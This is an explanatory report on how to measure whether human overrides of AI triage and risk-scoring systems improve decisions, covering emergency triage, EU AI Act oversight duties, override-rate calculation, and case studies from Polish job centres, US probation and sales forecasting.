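# Measuring whether human overrides improve AI triage

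## AI triage and the people who can overrule it

Triage means sorting people by urgency or risk when a service cannot attend to all of them at once. Emergency departments triage patients on arrival, and ambulance services triage callers by telephone. Child protection agencies, courts, welfare offices and immigration authorities do something similar when they rank cases by risk. Some of these bodies now use artificial intelligence (AI) to propose or assign the ranking, and a member of staff can usually change the result. The overseer is the person who sees the AI's output and has the authority to change it. An override is a final decision by the overseer that differs from the AI's output for that case. Institutions treat the power to override as a safeguard, but overseers also make mistakes, so finding out whether overrides improve decisions requires measurement.

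### One visit to an emergency department

When a 58-year-old woman walks into an emergency department with nausea and an aching jaw, a triage nurse asks what brought her in, writes down the main complaint in a few words, and measures her vital signs, such as pulse and blood pressure. The nurse then assigns her an urgency level.

The most common triage scale in the United States is the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), which runs from level 1, the most urgent, to level 5. According to ACEP Now (2023), the magazine of the American College of Emergency Physicians, severely abnormal vital signs point towards level 1 or 2. The choice between levels 3, 4 and 5 depends mostly on how much of the department's resources the nurse expects the patient to need, and it involves a good deal of intuition. The most urgent patients see a clinician within minutes, and the least urgent often go to a separate stream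 for quick treatment. Nurses assign between 50 and 70 percent of patients to level 3, where waits are long and the clinical course is uncertain.

An AI triage system uses much the same information as the nurse. In *Psychological safety and perceived risk...* (2026), Jiang, Kong and colleagues studied a system that nine pilot hospitals in Shanghai had introduced. The software takes the vital signs from the hospital's information system, analyses the text of the complaint, and recommends a category from Level I to Level IV, based on the ESI, with some supporting information. The nurse can accept, question or override the recommendation, drawing on direct observation of the patient and the hospital's own rules. Physicians do not routinely take part at this stage, so the nurse is responsible for the final level.

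A nurse can also change the result earlier, by taking the pulse again or rewording the complaint so that the software returns a different level. This is not an override, because the nurse's final decision matches the software's output. A log that stores only the last output and the final level would show agreement.

Suppose the woman with the aching jaw is having a heart attack. If the software returns a low-urgency level and the nurse lets it stand, the hospital has under-triaged her, giving her a lower priority than her case warranted, and her condition worsens while she waits. Now suppose a 24-year-old man with a sprained wrist has run in from the car park. The software returns level 2 because his pulse is racing, and he takes up a bed and a physician's time that someone else needed. This is over-triage, a higher priority than the case warranted. An override can correct either error or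 cause it.

Rates of under-triage and over-triage depend a good deal on who defines them. In *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* (2026), Alamoudi, Gai and colleagues reviewed real-world studies of automated triage and found only four that qualified, with under-triage between 2% and 17.2% and over-triage between 8% and 29%. All four tools followed fixed rules or decision trees, so the figures may not apply to systems that learn from data. In one of the four studies, from Finland, the tool matched the nurse's level of urgency in 53.7% of 877 cases and set it too low in 17.2%, yet the researchers rated 97.6% of its results as safe. They counted a result as unsafe only when the nurse judged the case urgent and the tool advised non-urgent care or self-care.

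Nurses also mistriage patients when they work without AI. Sax and colleagues analysed 5.3 million visits to 21 American hospitals that used the ESI and, as ACEP Now reported, found that about one patient in three was assigned the wrong level. Of the patients who went on to need life-stabilising treatment, only 66 percent had been assigned level 1 or 2. Black patients, people from poorer neighbourhoods and people with complex medical histories were at particularly high risk of being mistriaged. So there is no good reason to presume that the nurse is right when nurse and software disagree.

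### Three ways to share the decision

In the Shanghai system, the software recommends a triage level and the nurse decides. An override is therefore a final level that differs from the recommended one, and each recommendation the nurse sees is an opportunity to override.

A hospital can instead divide the cases between person and AI. *Beyond Benchmarks*, a paper on evaluating general-purpose medical AI, proposes that hospitals accept the output where tests predict a clear success, reject it where they predict a probable failure, and have people review the borderline cases. A nurse can then override the AI only in cases that arrive with a proposed triage level. If the software passes a patient on without one, the nurse is making an ordinary triage decision. The nurse cannot correct errors among the automatically accepted cases, so avoiding them depends heavily on the rule that sorts the cases.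 The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, doubts that software will reliably hand over the cases it cannot manage. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the agency points out that a system may register high uncertainty and still proceed if its designers built in no mechanism for deferring to a person.

In another arrangement, the AI decides and a person supervises. Some primary care services already use automated tools to route patients before a clinician is involved. An override here means stopping or reversing a decision, which may already have taken effect. For example, a supervisor who finds in yesterday's log that the software sent a patient with chest pain to a routine appointment can call the patient back, but only after a day's delay. Where volumes are high, supervisors may check only a sample of decisions,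 and the EDPS observes that errors outside the sample can then go unnoticed.

Overseeing an AI system involves more than overriding it. Gaube, Langer and colleagues, in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), distinguish real-time oversight, in which someone halts or corrects a single output, from systemic oversight, in which someone monitors results over many cases and redesigns or retrains the system. An engineer who retrains a triage model after a month of poor results has intervened, perhaps usefully, but has not overridden any of its outputs.

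How a system is used may also differ from its formal role. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, and where it is strong, an advisory system comes close to deciding by itself. The EDPS gives the example of a tool that police in Durham, England, introduced in 2017 to rate suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final say but frequently followed the rating. The agency regards this as a classic case of automation bias, but frequent agreement alone is weak evidence, since officers would also often agree with a tool that was often right.

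Experiments give firmer evidence, because the researchers know which outputs are wrong. The EDPS describes one in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI. Accuracy fell significantly when the suggestions were wrong, including among experienced readers. In another experiment, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients described in vignettes. Their choices became less accurate when a wrong recommendation came with a limited but easily understood explanation. Adding explanations to a triage screen therefore may not help nurses catch the AI's errors, and could make them more confident in a bad recommendation.

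### Why institutions rely on the overseer

One reason to have a human overseer is that a clinician can notice what a system reading only vital signs and a line of text cannot, such as a grey face, a slurred answer or a relative who says that this is not how the patient normally behaves. Regulators can examine a product centrally and a hospital can test it on its own patients, but *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (2026) explains that much of the governance still falls to the individual provider in the room, who presumably knows the patient and the setting. According to BMJ Future Health (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review AI outputs before anyone acts on them. The same article notes that hospitals often develop emergency department risk scores locally and that these scores are often unregulated.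 In such a department, the nurse may be the main safeguard.

W. Nicholson Price II, a legal scholar at the University of Michigan, thinks the present system relies too heavily on individual clinicians to check each recommendation, according to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026). Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues are harsher. In a *Lancet* viewpoint that the health forum HIFA summarised under the title *Who's really in the loop?* (2026), they call the human in the loop more a symbolic reassurance than a substantive protection. They argue, among other things, that clinicians work under constraints that prevent them from seriously questioning an output, and that a single reviewer, presumed neutral, will not detect some harms to people who face several intersecting disadvantages.

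The EDPS warns that organisations may test a system less thoroughly because they expect staff to catch its errors. If so, human oversight could make the AI worse, and a study that counted only the errors staff caught would not measure that effect.

The two camps disagree mainly about how often overseers catch errors under ordinary working conditions and how often they introduce new ones. Neither the recommendations nor the critiques settle the question.

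### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act (2024) lists "emergency healthcare patient triage systems" as high-risk in point 5 of Annex III, along with systems that classify emergency calls or set priorities for dispatching police, firefighters and medical aid. Two articles of the Act deal with the people who oversee these systems.

*Beyond Automation*, a paper on medical responsibility, explains that Article 14 requires providers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, to a degree that fits each system's risk, autonomy and context of use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capabilities and limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output, and disregard, override, reverse or interrupt it where appropriate. Article 26 requires organisations that use the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence,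 training, authority and support. *The EU AI Act*, a compliance guide for healthcare facilities, adds structured override protocols as good practice. Neither article sets a share of errors that overseers must catch, so a hospital could meet both duties and still not know whether its nurses' overrides help patients.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them shortly before that date. They now begin on 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because Annex III lists their use, and on 2 August 2028 for AI that is high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of a product, under the laws in Annex I. Those laws still include the regulations on medical devices and in vitro diagnostics.

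Triage software can count as both an emergency triage system and a medical device. The Omnibus clarifies that the provider of such software follows the conformity assessment in the product law, but it has no express rule on which starting date applies. On a literal reading, the Annex III date would still bind the system in December 2027, but a provider might argue for the later date.

For medical devices, the European Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 where product law already gives equivalent protection, so that some of the AI Act's requirements can be limited. The requirements that can be limited are in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, which include the design duty in Article 14 but not the hospital's duty in Article 26.

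The Act will apply to a high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. This deadline affects welfare and immigration offices, and public hospitals insofar as they count as public authorities.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to human intervention in certain solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right not to be subject to automated decision-making* places this intervention at the final stage, where a person can confirm or change the result. According to *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, a decision may still count as "solely automated" if a clinician is formally involved but routinely defers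 to the AI.

### What an overseer needs

The EDPS names four conditions for effective oversight, taken from Sterz and colleagues (2024). The system must provide a means to intervene. The overseer needs the information to evaluate its decisions, the agency to override them when appropriate, and "fitting intentions", meaning a real commitment to reducing risk for the people affected. Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen, from a collaboration between Duke Health and Erasmus MC in Rotterdam, wrote a commentary that Duke Health presented as *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop*. It lists knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them and practical ability to intervene. The main differences are time, which the EDPS treats separately as something employers must provide, and intentions, which the commentary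 does not list.

Poland's employment service lacked several of these between 2014 and 2019. An algorithm sorted job seekers into three categories that determined their level of support, and advisers had formal authority to change the category. But according to the EDPS, advisers had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to override, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides for fear of scrutiny from above. An evaluator who found few overrides in such an office could learn almost nothing from that about the quality of the algorithm or of the advisers' judgement.

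Reviewers can understand a system and have the power to overrule it, yet still lack the right intentions. Australia's Robodebt scheme matched tax records against the income that welfare recipients had reported and issued debt notices where the two differed. Staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices, but management set volume targets, and many employees processed them without proper review. The EDPS also reports on a field experiment by the EU's Joint Research Centre, in which 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending worked with either an AI designed to reduce bias or one that was not. Participants were no more likely to follow fair recommendations than unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

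Nurses' agency at a triage desk depends partly on what they expect to happen if they overrule the software and are wrong. Jiang and colleagues asked 162 nurses in the Shanghai hospitals whether they felt able to use, question or report concerns about the AI's recommendations without fear of blame. Those who did had more favourable attitudes towards the system (standardised coefficient 0.401). The survey relied on self-reports from a single point in time and did not examine actual overrides, so it does not show whether nurses who feel safe also catch more errors.

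Good conditions make useful overrides possible, and an evaluator still has to check that they occur. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. Their most demanding standard, which they call synergy, has the person intervene on wrong outputs and leave sound ones alone, up to the point where the two together outperform either alone. To hold a triage desk to that standard, an evaluator needs answers to four questions:

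- How often do overseers override the outputs that they see and could change?
- What kind of override is each one? Moving a patient up because she looks worse than her numbers is a different act from moving a patient down because the beds are full.
- Was the override right, judged against a reference standard, meaning an independent judgement or an outcome that does not simply repeat the nurse's opinion or the software's?
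- Do problematic decisions, such as those that treat like cases unequally, become rarer once the institution returns what it has learned from overrides to its staff or uses it to change the AI?

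## Counting overrides

The override rate is the share of cases in which the overseer's final decision differs from the AI's output. Triage software already stores both, so the rate is easy to calculate, but it depends heavily on which cases are included. Two triage desks with the same override rate can also catch very different numbers of the AI's errors.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) describes human oversight as a centrepiece of global efforts to regulate government algorithms. An agency that must show that its staff actually oversee an algorithm may well report the override rate, since it is very easy to calculate.

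### What to record for each case

An evaluator counts overrides from a log, which should let someone who was not in the room work out what the overseer saw and did, and in what order. For the woman with the aching jaw, a usable entry might look like this:

| What the log holds | Example | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's output, with the time, the software version and the inputs | Level 4 at 14:02, from a pulse of 88 and "nausea, sore jaw" | Counting outputs and finding repeat runs with changed inputs |
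| Whether the nurse opened the output | Opened at 14:03 | Leaving out outputs that nobody saw |
| The nurse's own level before seeing the output, if the hospital asked for one | Level 2 | Separating cases where the AI changed her mind from cases where she already agreed |
| The final decision | Level 2 | Identifying the override |
| The reason | "Grey and sweating" | Sorting overrides into types |
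| Time spent | 40 seconds | Finding reviews too fast to be real |
| The overseer, as a code | Nurse 17 | Seeing whether a few people make most of the overrides |
| The later outcome | Heart attack confirmed at 15:10 | Judging whether the override was right |

The outcome usually arrives hours or days later and is often stored in another computer system, so the hospital needs a way to link it to the triage entry. It also matters that the log identifies each nurse by a code instead of a name. The EDPS notes that operators may avoid overriding the system because they fear the consequences if it later proves right, and a log with names could add to that fear.

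The nurse's first judgement is the most burdensome entry to record. She has to choose a level before the software shows its own, which takes time at a busy desk, and committing to a level may make her slower to change her mind. A hospital can limit both problems by asking for a first judgement only in a random sample of cases.

*Safety and accuracy of AI in triaging patients in the emergency department* describes how researchers at King Saud Medical City in Riyadh collected first judgements without disrupting triage. The emergency physician triaged each patient as usual. A research assistant then entered the same patient's information into ChatGPT, running on GPT-4, and recorded the level it gave. Where the two levels differed, the consultant on duty assessed the case without knowing either level.

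The physicians did not have ChatGPT's triage level when they triaged, so they had nothing to override and the design cannot produce an override rate. It measures how often a physician and the software disagree when neither influences the other. An evaluator needs a first judgement to measure this. The design also misses shared mistakes, because when the physician and ChatGPT made the same one, the case counted as agreement and the consultant never saw it.

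### Choosing the denominator

The override rate is a simple fraction:

override rate = overrides ÷ AI outputs that an overseer saw and could have changed

Suppose triage software assigns 1,000 triage levels in a week. Nurses open 600 of them, each time after recording their own level. The software's level differs from the nurse's in 120 of those 600 cases. The nurse overrides the software in 48 of the 120 by keeping her own level, and switches to the software's level in the other 72. There are no overrides in the 480 cases where the two levels match.

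| Denominator | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All outputs | 48 ÷ 1,000 | 4.8% |
| Outputs that a nurse opened | 48 ÷ 600 | 8% |
| Outputs that differed from the nurse's first judgement | 48 ÷ 120 | 40% |

A hospital could calculate any of these figures correctly and publish it as its override rate, but only the 8% fits the formula. The 4.8% depends on how often nurses look at outputs as well as how they respond to them, so it would fall if nurses stopped opening the screen.

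The 40% is the most useful figure for studying the software's influence. Nurse and software ended up with the same level in 552 of the 600 opened cases, but in 480 of those the nurse had got there on her own. That agreement would have occurred without the software, and it is no evidence of how she would respond to an output she doubted. In the other 72 cases the software changed her mind. A log without first judgements shows 552 identical agreements, and an evaluator could not tell a desk where nurses nearly always give way from one where they rarely disagree to begin with. (Giving way may of course be the right thing to do, if the software was right.)

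The denominator should include only outputs the nurse could have changed. If a hospital's rules let nurses raise a patient's urgency but never lower it, a nurse cannot override a level 1, the most urgent level, so level 1 outputs should be excluded. A nurse who disagrees with the software may also change the inputs and run it again, and that disagreement isn't counted as an override. To detect this, the evaluator can count each patient once and measure how often the final level differs from the first output the nurse saw. A large gap between this figure and the override rate suggests that nurses are settling their disagreements by changing the inputs.

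### What an override log leaves out

Much of an overseer's influence can go unrecorded in the override log, as it did in Polish job centres. The algorithm there sorted job seekers into three categories, called profiles. It was a fixed scoring formula that did not learn from data, but the counsellors were in the same position as a nurse with a triage recommendation. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska explain in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that the formula used 24 questions. The software answered eight of them, such as age and education, from existing records. For the other sixteen, a counsellor interviewed the job seeker and picked answers from a fixed list, which the ministry advised counsellors not to show the job seeker.

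People's answers often did not fit the list. One question was what made it difficult to take up work, and none of its 22 possible answers covered homelessness or a criminal record. One counsellor told the researchers that she ticked "too much competition" for a homeless person if she thought the only obstacle was not having an address. If she thought the obstacle was personal hygiene, she ticked a lack of job search skills and self-presentation. Other people gave conditional answers. Someone might agree to a three-hour daily commute if the pay was good enough, and the counsellor had to decide on the spot whether that counted as willingness to commute.

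Each of these choices could change the score. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur (2025) report in *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* that counsellors sometimes used data entry to influence the profile the software produced. In *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022) describe such workarounds as invisible, because nobody overtly corrects the algorithm. The final profile in the log then matches the proposed one.

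Job seekers could do something similar. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, an article on the system's withdrawal, reports that the Panoptykon Foundation, a digital rights organisation, published the interview questions and scoring rules after a court case, and that some people then used them to game their results.

A hospital can find some of this by storing every set of inputs with its output. Pulse readings that change just before a nurse accepts a level are worth checking, although taking a second reading is often good nursing. Stored inputs would have helped less in Poland, where the counsellor interpreted the answer before entering anything. To catch that, an evaluator would have to sit in on interviews or have a second counsellor code the same conversation.

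Override counts also have a gap when staff stop looking at the AI altogether. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) describes a four-week trial of SHAKED, a tool that offers clinical suggestions and runs on several large language models. The trial covered 1,138 patients in two parallel units of a busy emergency department, only one of which had the tool. Doctors' use of SHAKED fell from 68% to 30% over the study period. Each additional hour on shift also reduced the odds that a doctor would open it by 28% (odds ratio 0.72, 95% confidence interval 0.62 to 0.83).

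A 28% fall in the odds is smaller than a 28% fall in probability when use is high, but it adds up over a shift. If a doctor starts a shift with a 60% chance of opening the tool (odds of 1.5 to 1) and the odds fall by 28% every hour, the chance drops to about 52% after one hour, 29% after four and 10% after eight.

Poor suggestions do not seem to explain the decline, since expert reviewers rated 99 of 100 sampled outputs as clinically appropriate. Yesil attributes it to fatigue, which is plausible. But other things also change during a shift, including queue length and the kind of patient the doctor sees, and the trial's usage figures are not enough to separate their effects from those of fatigue.

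The trial counted how often doctors opened SHAKED, not how often they overrode it, and SHAKED was not a triage system. Still, the same pattern in triage would distort an override rate calculated over all outputs. Suppose doctors always reject 10% of the outputs they open. If the share they open falls from 68% to 30%, the override rate falls from 6.8% to 3%, even though the doctors judge the outputs they read just as they did before.

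Dividing overrides by opened outputs corrects the denominator, but the rate can still be biased by which outputs doctors choose to open. Doctors in the trial had about three times the odds of using SHAKED for radiology consultations (odds ratio 2.98), so the cases in which they opened it were not a random sample. An override rate from those cases may not apply to the ones they skipped. Average length of stay was 4.9 hours in both units, but doctors used SHAKED too rarely for this to show much about how opening it every time would affect patients.

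### Why the rate cannot measure quality

The override rate does not measure how good the overrides were, even when the log is complete and the denominator is right. Suppose that at each of three triage desks, nurses see 1,000 outputs, 50 of which are wrong, and make 50 overrides. Suppose also that a nurse who overrides a wrong output always moves the patient to the right level.

| Desk | Wrong outputs overridden | Right outputs overridden | Wrong final decisions |
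|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| C | 0 | 50 | 100 |

All three desks have an override rate of 5%. Nurses at desk A correct every error. At desk B they correct 25 errors and introduce 25 new ones, so the number of wrong decisions is the same as if they had always followed the software. At desk C they double the number of wrong decisions. Actual results can be worse than the table shows, because triage scales have several levels and a nurse can replace one wrong level with another.

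An identity connects the rate to the quantities that matter. Let e be the AI's error rate, meaning the share of outputs that are wrong. Let d be the detection rate, the share of wrong outputs that overseers override, and let f be the share of right outputs that they override. Among N outputs, e × N are wrong, and overseers override d of those. The other (1 − e) × N are right, and overseers override f of those. Adding the two groups and dividing by N gives:

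override rate = e × d + (1 − e) × f

At desk B, e is 0.05, d is 0.5 and f is 25 ÷ 950, or about 0.026. The wrong outputs and the right ones each contribute 2.5 percentage points, for a total of 5%.

The equation has one known quantity, the override rate, and three unknowns. A fall in the override rate after staff receive feedback is therefore hard to interpret, because the AI may have improved or the nurses may have stopped checking.

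If an evaluator can estimate the error rate, though, the identity becomes more useful, because it limits what the other two numbers can be. When the override rate is lower than the error rate, overseers must be missing some errors:

d can be at most override rate ÷ e

A desk with a 2% override rate and a 10% error rate catches at most a fifth of the errors, however good its nurses are. When the override rate is higher than the error rate, some of the overrides must be needless:

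f must be at least (override rate − e) ÷ (1 − e)

If nurses override 30% of outputs and only 5% are wrong, they override at least 26% of the right ones. We can infer very little from an override rate closer to the error rate. If the two are equal, as at desks A, B and C, the detection rate could be anything from zero to 100%.

These limits hold only if both rates cover the same cases. An error rate from the manufacturer's testing, or from all patients when nurses opened only some of the outputs, could give the wrong upper limit. The evaluator also needs a reference standard to establish the error rate, and a log of outputs and final decisions does not contain one.

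### Override rates in Polish job centres

Published override rates for the Polish system range from well under 1% to almost 4%. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska cite a 2015 ministry document in which counsellors changed the profile in 0.58% of all profiling cases. AlgorithmWatch, also using early statistics, gives just under 1%. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur put corrections below 4% but give no year. Overrides may have become more common over time, or the 4% figure may be a cautious upper limit. The denominator in each case appears to be the number of profilings, which suits the formula because a counsellor handled every profiling and could refuse the result.

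In the same ministry data, 49.3% of counsellors had changed a profile at least once, so the overrides behind the 0.58% figure came from many counsellors. In 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people per counsellor. If every counsellor had profiled that many people once, 0.58% would come to between one and two overrides per counsellor, or about three for each counsellor who had ever made one. So about half of the counsellors knew how to override a profile and had been willing to, but did so very rarely.

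A national average can also hide large differences between offices. AlgorithmWatch describes job centres where the computer in effect made the decision and others where staff treated the profile as one part of a broader assessment. If all offices were the same size, the national rate would still be 0.58% if one office in ten overrode the computer in 5.8% of cases and the rest never did.

Overriding took more effort than accepting, because a counsellor who disagreed with the proposed profile had to type a justification. The software also displayed a warning that it recorded all changes of profile. The ministry could see those changes and might check them. According to Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, having to justify changes was one reason counsellors were reluctant to override. AlgorithmWatch also cites lack of time and fear of repercussions from supervisors.

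The average interview lasted 5.2 minutes in December 2014, so a justification that took two minutes to write would have lengthened it by almost 40%.

Automation bias alone does not adequately explain the low override rate. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska found that staff were reluctant to overrule the algorithm even though they were critical of it. AlgorithmWatch reports that in an official evaluation, 44% of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed. GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019) attributes the 44% to staff, not job centres. Such criticism is unusual among people who defer to a machine because they trust it. Sztandar-Sztanderska's *How Context Matters* (2025) argues that earlier research concentrated on the cognitive limits of overseers, and identifies four other kinds of influence on Polish staff: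 policy, organisation, professionalism and technology.

The rules and customs for overriding also shaped which overrides counsellors made. The ministry's handbook advised them that they could change a profile when a person's attitude didn't seem to match his answers, which directed their attention to job seekers who might be cheating rather than to mistakes in the formula. Staff sometimes adjusted a profile to meet the job seeker's expectations, according to GISWatch. Some put homeless people in the third profile whatever their score, which gave them access to very little support. All of these changes would appear in a log as overrides if the counsellor made them openly, but none of them necessarily corrected an error.

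There were probably many errors to correct. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021), in *Are the algorithms misleading?*, conclude that the algorithm failed to meet basic methodological standards. The data about job seekers were unreliable, and the designers fitted the formula to assumptions they had made in advance. One such assumption was the size of each group. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur use internal documents to show that the ministry tuned the formula to put about 20% of unemployed people in the first profile, 60% in the second and 20% in the third. The ministry later changed the target to 15%, 70% and 15%, which it estimated would affect the categorisation of more than 10% of the unemployed.

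That estimate gives a rough ceiling on detection. The law required each person's profile to match their needs, and adjusting the formula didn't change anyone's needs. If only one profile suits each person, then everyone whose profile changed had the wrong one either before or after the adjustment, so at least one version of the formula was wrong for 5% of people or more. If that version was running when the ministry counted overrides in 0.58% of cases, counsellors overrode at most about 12% of its errors, even if every override was justified. The share of errors they caught could be somewhat higher, because a counsellor who adjusted an answer during the interview may have prevented a wrong profile from appearing.

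Evaluators can check a triage system for the same imbalance of effort by counting the clicks, typed words and seconds needed to accept an output and to override it, and by finding out who sees the override afterwards. A hospital could also ask nurses on randomly chosen shifts to give a short reason for accepting as well as for overriding. If nurses override more often on those shifts, the extra work of disagreeing partly explains the earlier low rate.

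### Could there be a healthy range?

A manager who has only the override rate may want to set a healthy range for it, reasoning that very few overrides suggest rubber-stamping (staff approving outputs without considering them) and that very many suggest a poor tool or stubborn staff. We can use the identity to test such a range. Suppose a hospital chooses 5% to 15%.

Suppose a hospital reprimands nurses for rubber-stamping when their override rate is low. At one desk, the software is wrong in 2% of cases, and the nurses override every wrong output and no right ones. Their override rate is 2%, so the hospital reprimands them. At another desk, the software is wrong in 20% of cases, and the nurses override a quarter of the wrong outputs and 5% of the right ones. Their override rate is 9% (0.20 × 0.25 + 0.80 × 0.05), so they avoid a reprimand even though they miss three-quarters of the software's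 errors.

A universal band therefore makes no sense, but a hospital that has measured its software's error rate can calculate a local one. Suppose an audit finds that 8% of outputs are wrong, and the hospital wants nurses to override at least 75% of wrong outputs and at most 2% of right ones. The lowest override rate consistent with both targets is 0.08 × 0.75, or 6%. The highest is 0.08 + 0.92 × 0.02, or about 9.8%. If the true rate is outside that band, nurses are missing at least one target. A rate inside the band doesn't show that they are meeting both, since nurses who override half of the wrong outputs and 5% of the right ones miss both targets but have an override rate of 8.6%. The hospital also has to recalculate the band whenever the error rate changes, for instance after a software update or when a winter outbreak changes the mix of patients.

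Chance alone can also push the rate out of the band. If nurses see 600 outputs in a week and the underlying override rate is 8%, the weekly figure will usually fall between about 6% and 10%, even if the cases are independent. Figures for individual nurses are far less stable. A nurse with the same underlying rate who sees only 20 outputs has almost a one in five chance of making no overrides, so it would be unfair to treat that as a sign of carelessness.

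The Polish case gives some support to a weaker rule of investigating when the override rate is close to zero. Its tiny rate coincided with a flawed algorithm, heavy caseloads and a penalty on disagreement. One case cannot show how often a tiny rate signals trouble, and a very accurate system would also have a tiny rate. But an investigation is a small burden compared with years of unchecked errors.

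Where operators rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the European Data Protection Supervisor wants the organisation to presume that the system is deciding by itself and to apply effective oversight on that basis. A low override rate could reasonably trigger that presumption, even before anyone knows whether overrides are rare because the system is accurate. If it is accurate, the presumption does little harm, since it only means testing the system as thoroughly as if no nurse reviewed its recommendations.

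### Review time as a sign of rubber-stamping

Time spent on a case is the other easy-to-collect measure, and it is persuasive when it falls below the minimum the work requires. In one understaffed Polish job centre, an interview took about 7 minutes and staff processed 60 to 70 people a day, which comes to seven or eight hours of interviewing. The national average of 5.2 minutes left about 20 seconds for each of the sixteen questions the counsellor had to answer. In 2015, 69% of interviews took no more than 4 minutes, or 15 seconds a question.

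A counsellor would have 15 seconds to ask an open question, explain it if the person did not understand, listen to the reply and find the nearest match on a list of up to 22 answers. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska infer that the assessment risked being extremely superficial and that counsellors skipped some questions. The inference is strong because it rests on what a person can physically do in that time and assumes nothing about how carefully counsellors were thinking. The figures cover only the interview, but counsellors probably also spent very little time deciding whether to accept or refuse the profile.

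Above such a minimum, time is much weaker evidence. A triage nurse may accept an output in three seconds because she examined the patient first and the software's level matches her own. Another may leave the screen open for two minutes while she looks for a wheelchair. The starting point also matters, because timing from when the output appears leaves out what the nurse noticed at the bedside beforehand.

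Comparing fast and slow reviews in ordinary records can also mislead. Nurses tend to spend longer on difficult patients, and the software may be wrong about those patients more often, so slow reviews could contain more missed errors than fast ones. An evaluator could then mistakenly conclude that careful checking does harm.

A fairer test uses seeded cases, which are test cases with a known AI error placed among ordinary ones. The evaluator gives several nurses the same seeded cases and checks whether those who decide faster catch fewer of the errors. It is better still to vary the available time at random, so that differences in how careful the nurses are do not distort the comparison. If nurses catch far fewer errors when they have less than ten seconds, for example, the hospital has evidence for a minimum review time on that screen and for that kind of patient. It should be wary of making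 this minimum a rule, however, because a nurse who knows the hospital is timing her can wait ten seconds and then click "accept".

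## Sorting overrides into types

The override rate counts all overrides equally, but different types of override need different remedies. If a nurse raises a patient's priority because he looks grey, the software may need another input. Changing the software would not help if she lowers a patient's priority because every bed is full.

It helps to record five things about each override: its direction (up or down), its size (one level or several), its source (a policy or the overseer's own choice), its reach (one case or many) and the overseer's reason for it. Direction and size come directly from the override log. The reason is probably the most useful of the five, but it is also the hardest to record because someone has to judge it.

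### Direction and size

A nurse raises priority when she moves a woman with an aching jaw from level 4 to level 2, and lowers it when she moves a man with a sprained wrist from level 2 to level 3. Raising priority by mistake is called over-triage, and lowering it by mistake is called under-triage.

Overseers often override mostly in one direction. Probation officers in the US federal courts use the Post Conviction Risk Assessment (PCRA), which scores people on 15 risk factors and assigns them one of four risk levels. *Risk Assessment Overrides* (Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues, 2020) analysed 259,571 people whom officers first assessed between 2012 and 2017. Officers overrode the PCRA in 10.6% of cases and nearly always raised the level. One plausible reason is that officers may be held responsible if they lower someone's level and that person commits a new crime, while hardly anyone notices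 unnecessarily strict supervision.

In telephone triage, overrides usually lower the urgency. According to *Clinician-led secondary triage in England’s urgent care delivery*, clinicians who reassessed calls after a first triage lowered the urgency of 74% and raised that of 12%. *A Prospective, Observational Study Evaluating the Impact and Safety* covers 15,196 calls to a nurse line in which an emergency physician reviewed the decision software's recommendation. Physicians lowered the urgency in 34.0% of calls and raised it in 10.0%. The software had recommended immediate care in almost three-quarters of the calls, so physicians had many urgent recommendations they could lower. The direction of overrides depends on how cautious the tool's recommendations are as well as on what overseers fear.

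The direction of an override also depends on where the case starts, because a patient at the lowest level can only go up. The English clinicians lowered 92% of the calls first triaged as needing care within an hour and raised 63% of those first triaged to self-care. An evaluator should therefore measure direction separately for each starting level. In the probation data, officers raised about 15.5% of the people in the lowest level and lowered only about 0.15% of those in the highest, so they did tend to override upward.

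Sales forecasting offers unusually good evidence on whether an override's direction matters for its quality, because forecasts can soon be checked against actual sales. *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006) studied three manufacturers and a retailer, using data from 2003 to 2005. Software forecast the sales of each product, and staff could adjust the forecasts to allow for things like promotions. They adjusted 19% of about 66,000. The table gives the average error as a percentage of actual sales, after the researchers trimmed the most extreme values.

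| Adjustment | Error of the software's forecast | Error after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, raised | 29.1% | 39.6% |
| Manufacturers, lowered | 46.9% | 26.6% |
| Retailer, raised | 32.1% | 64.9% |
| Retailer, lowered | 40.9% | 28.5% |

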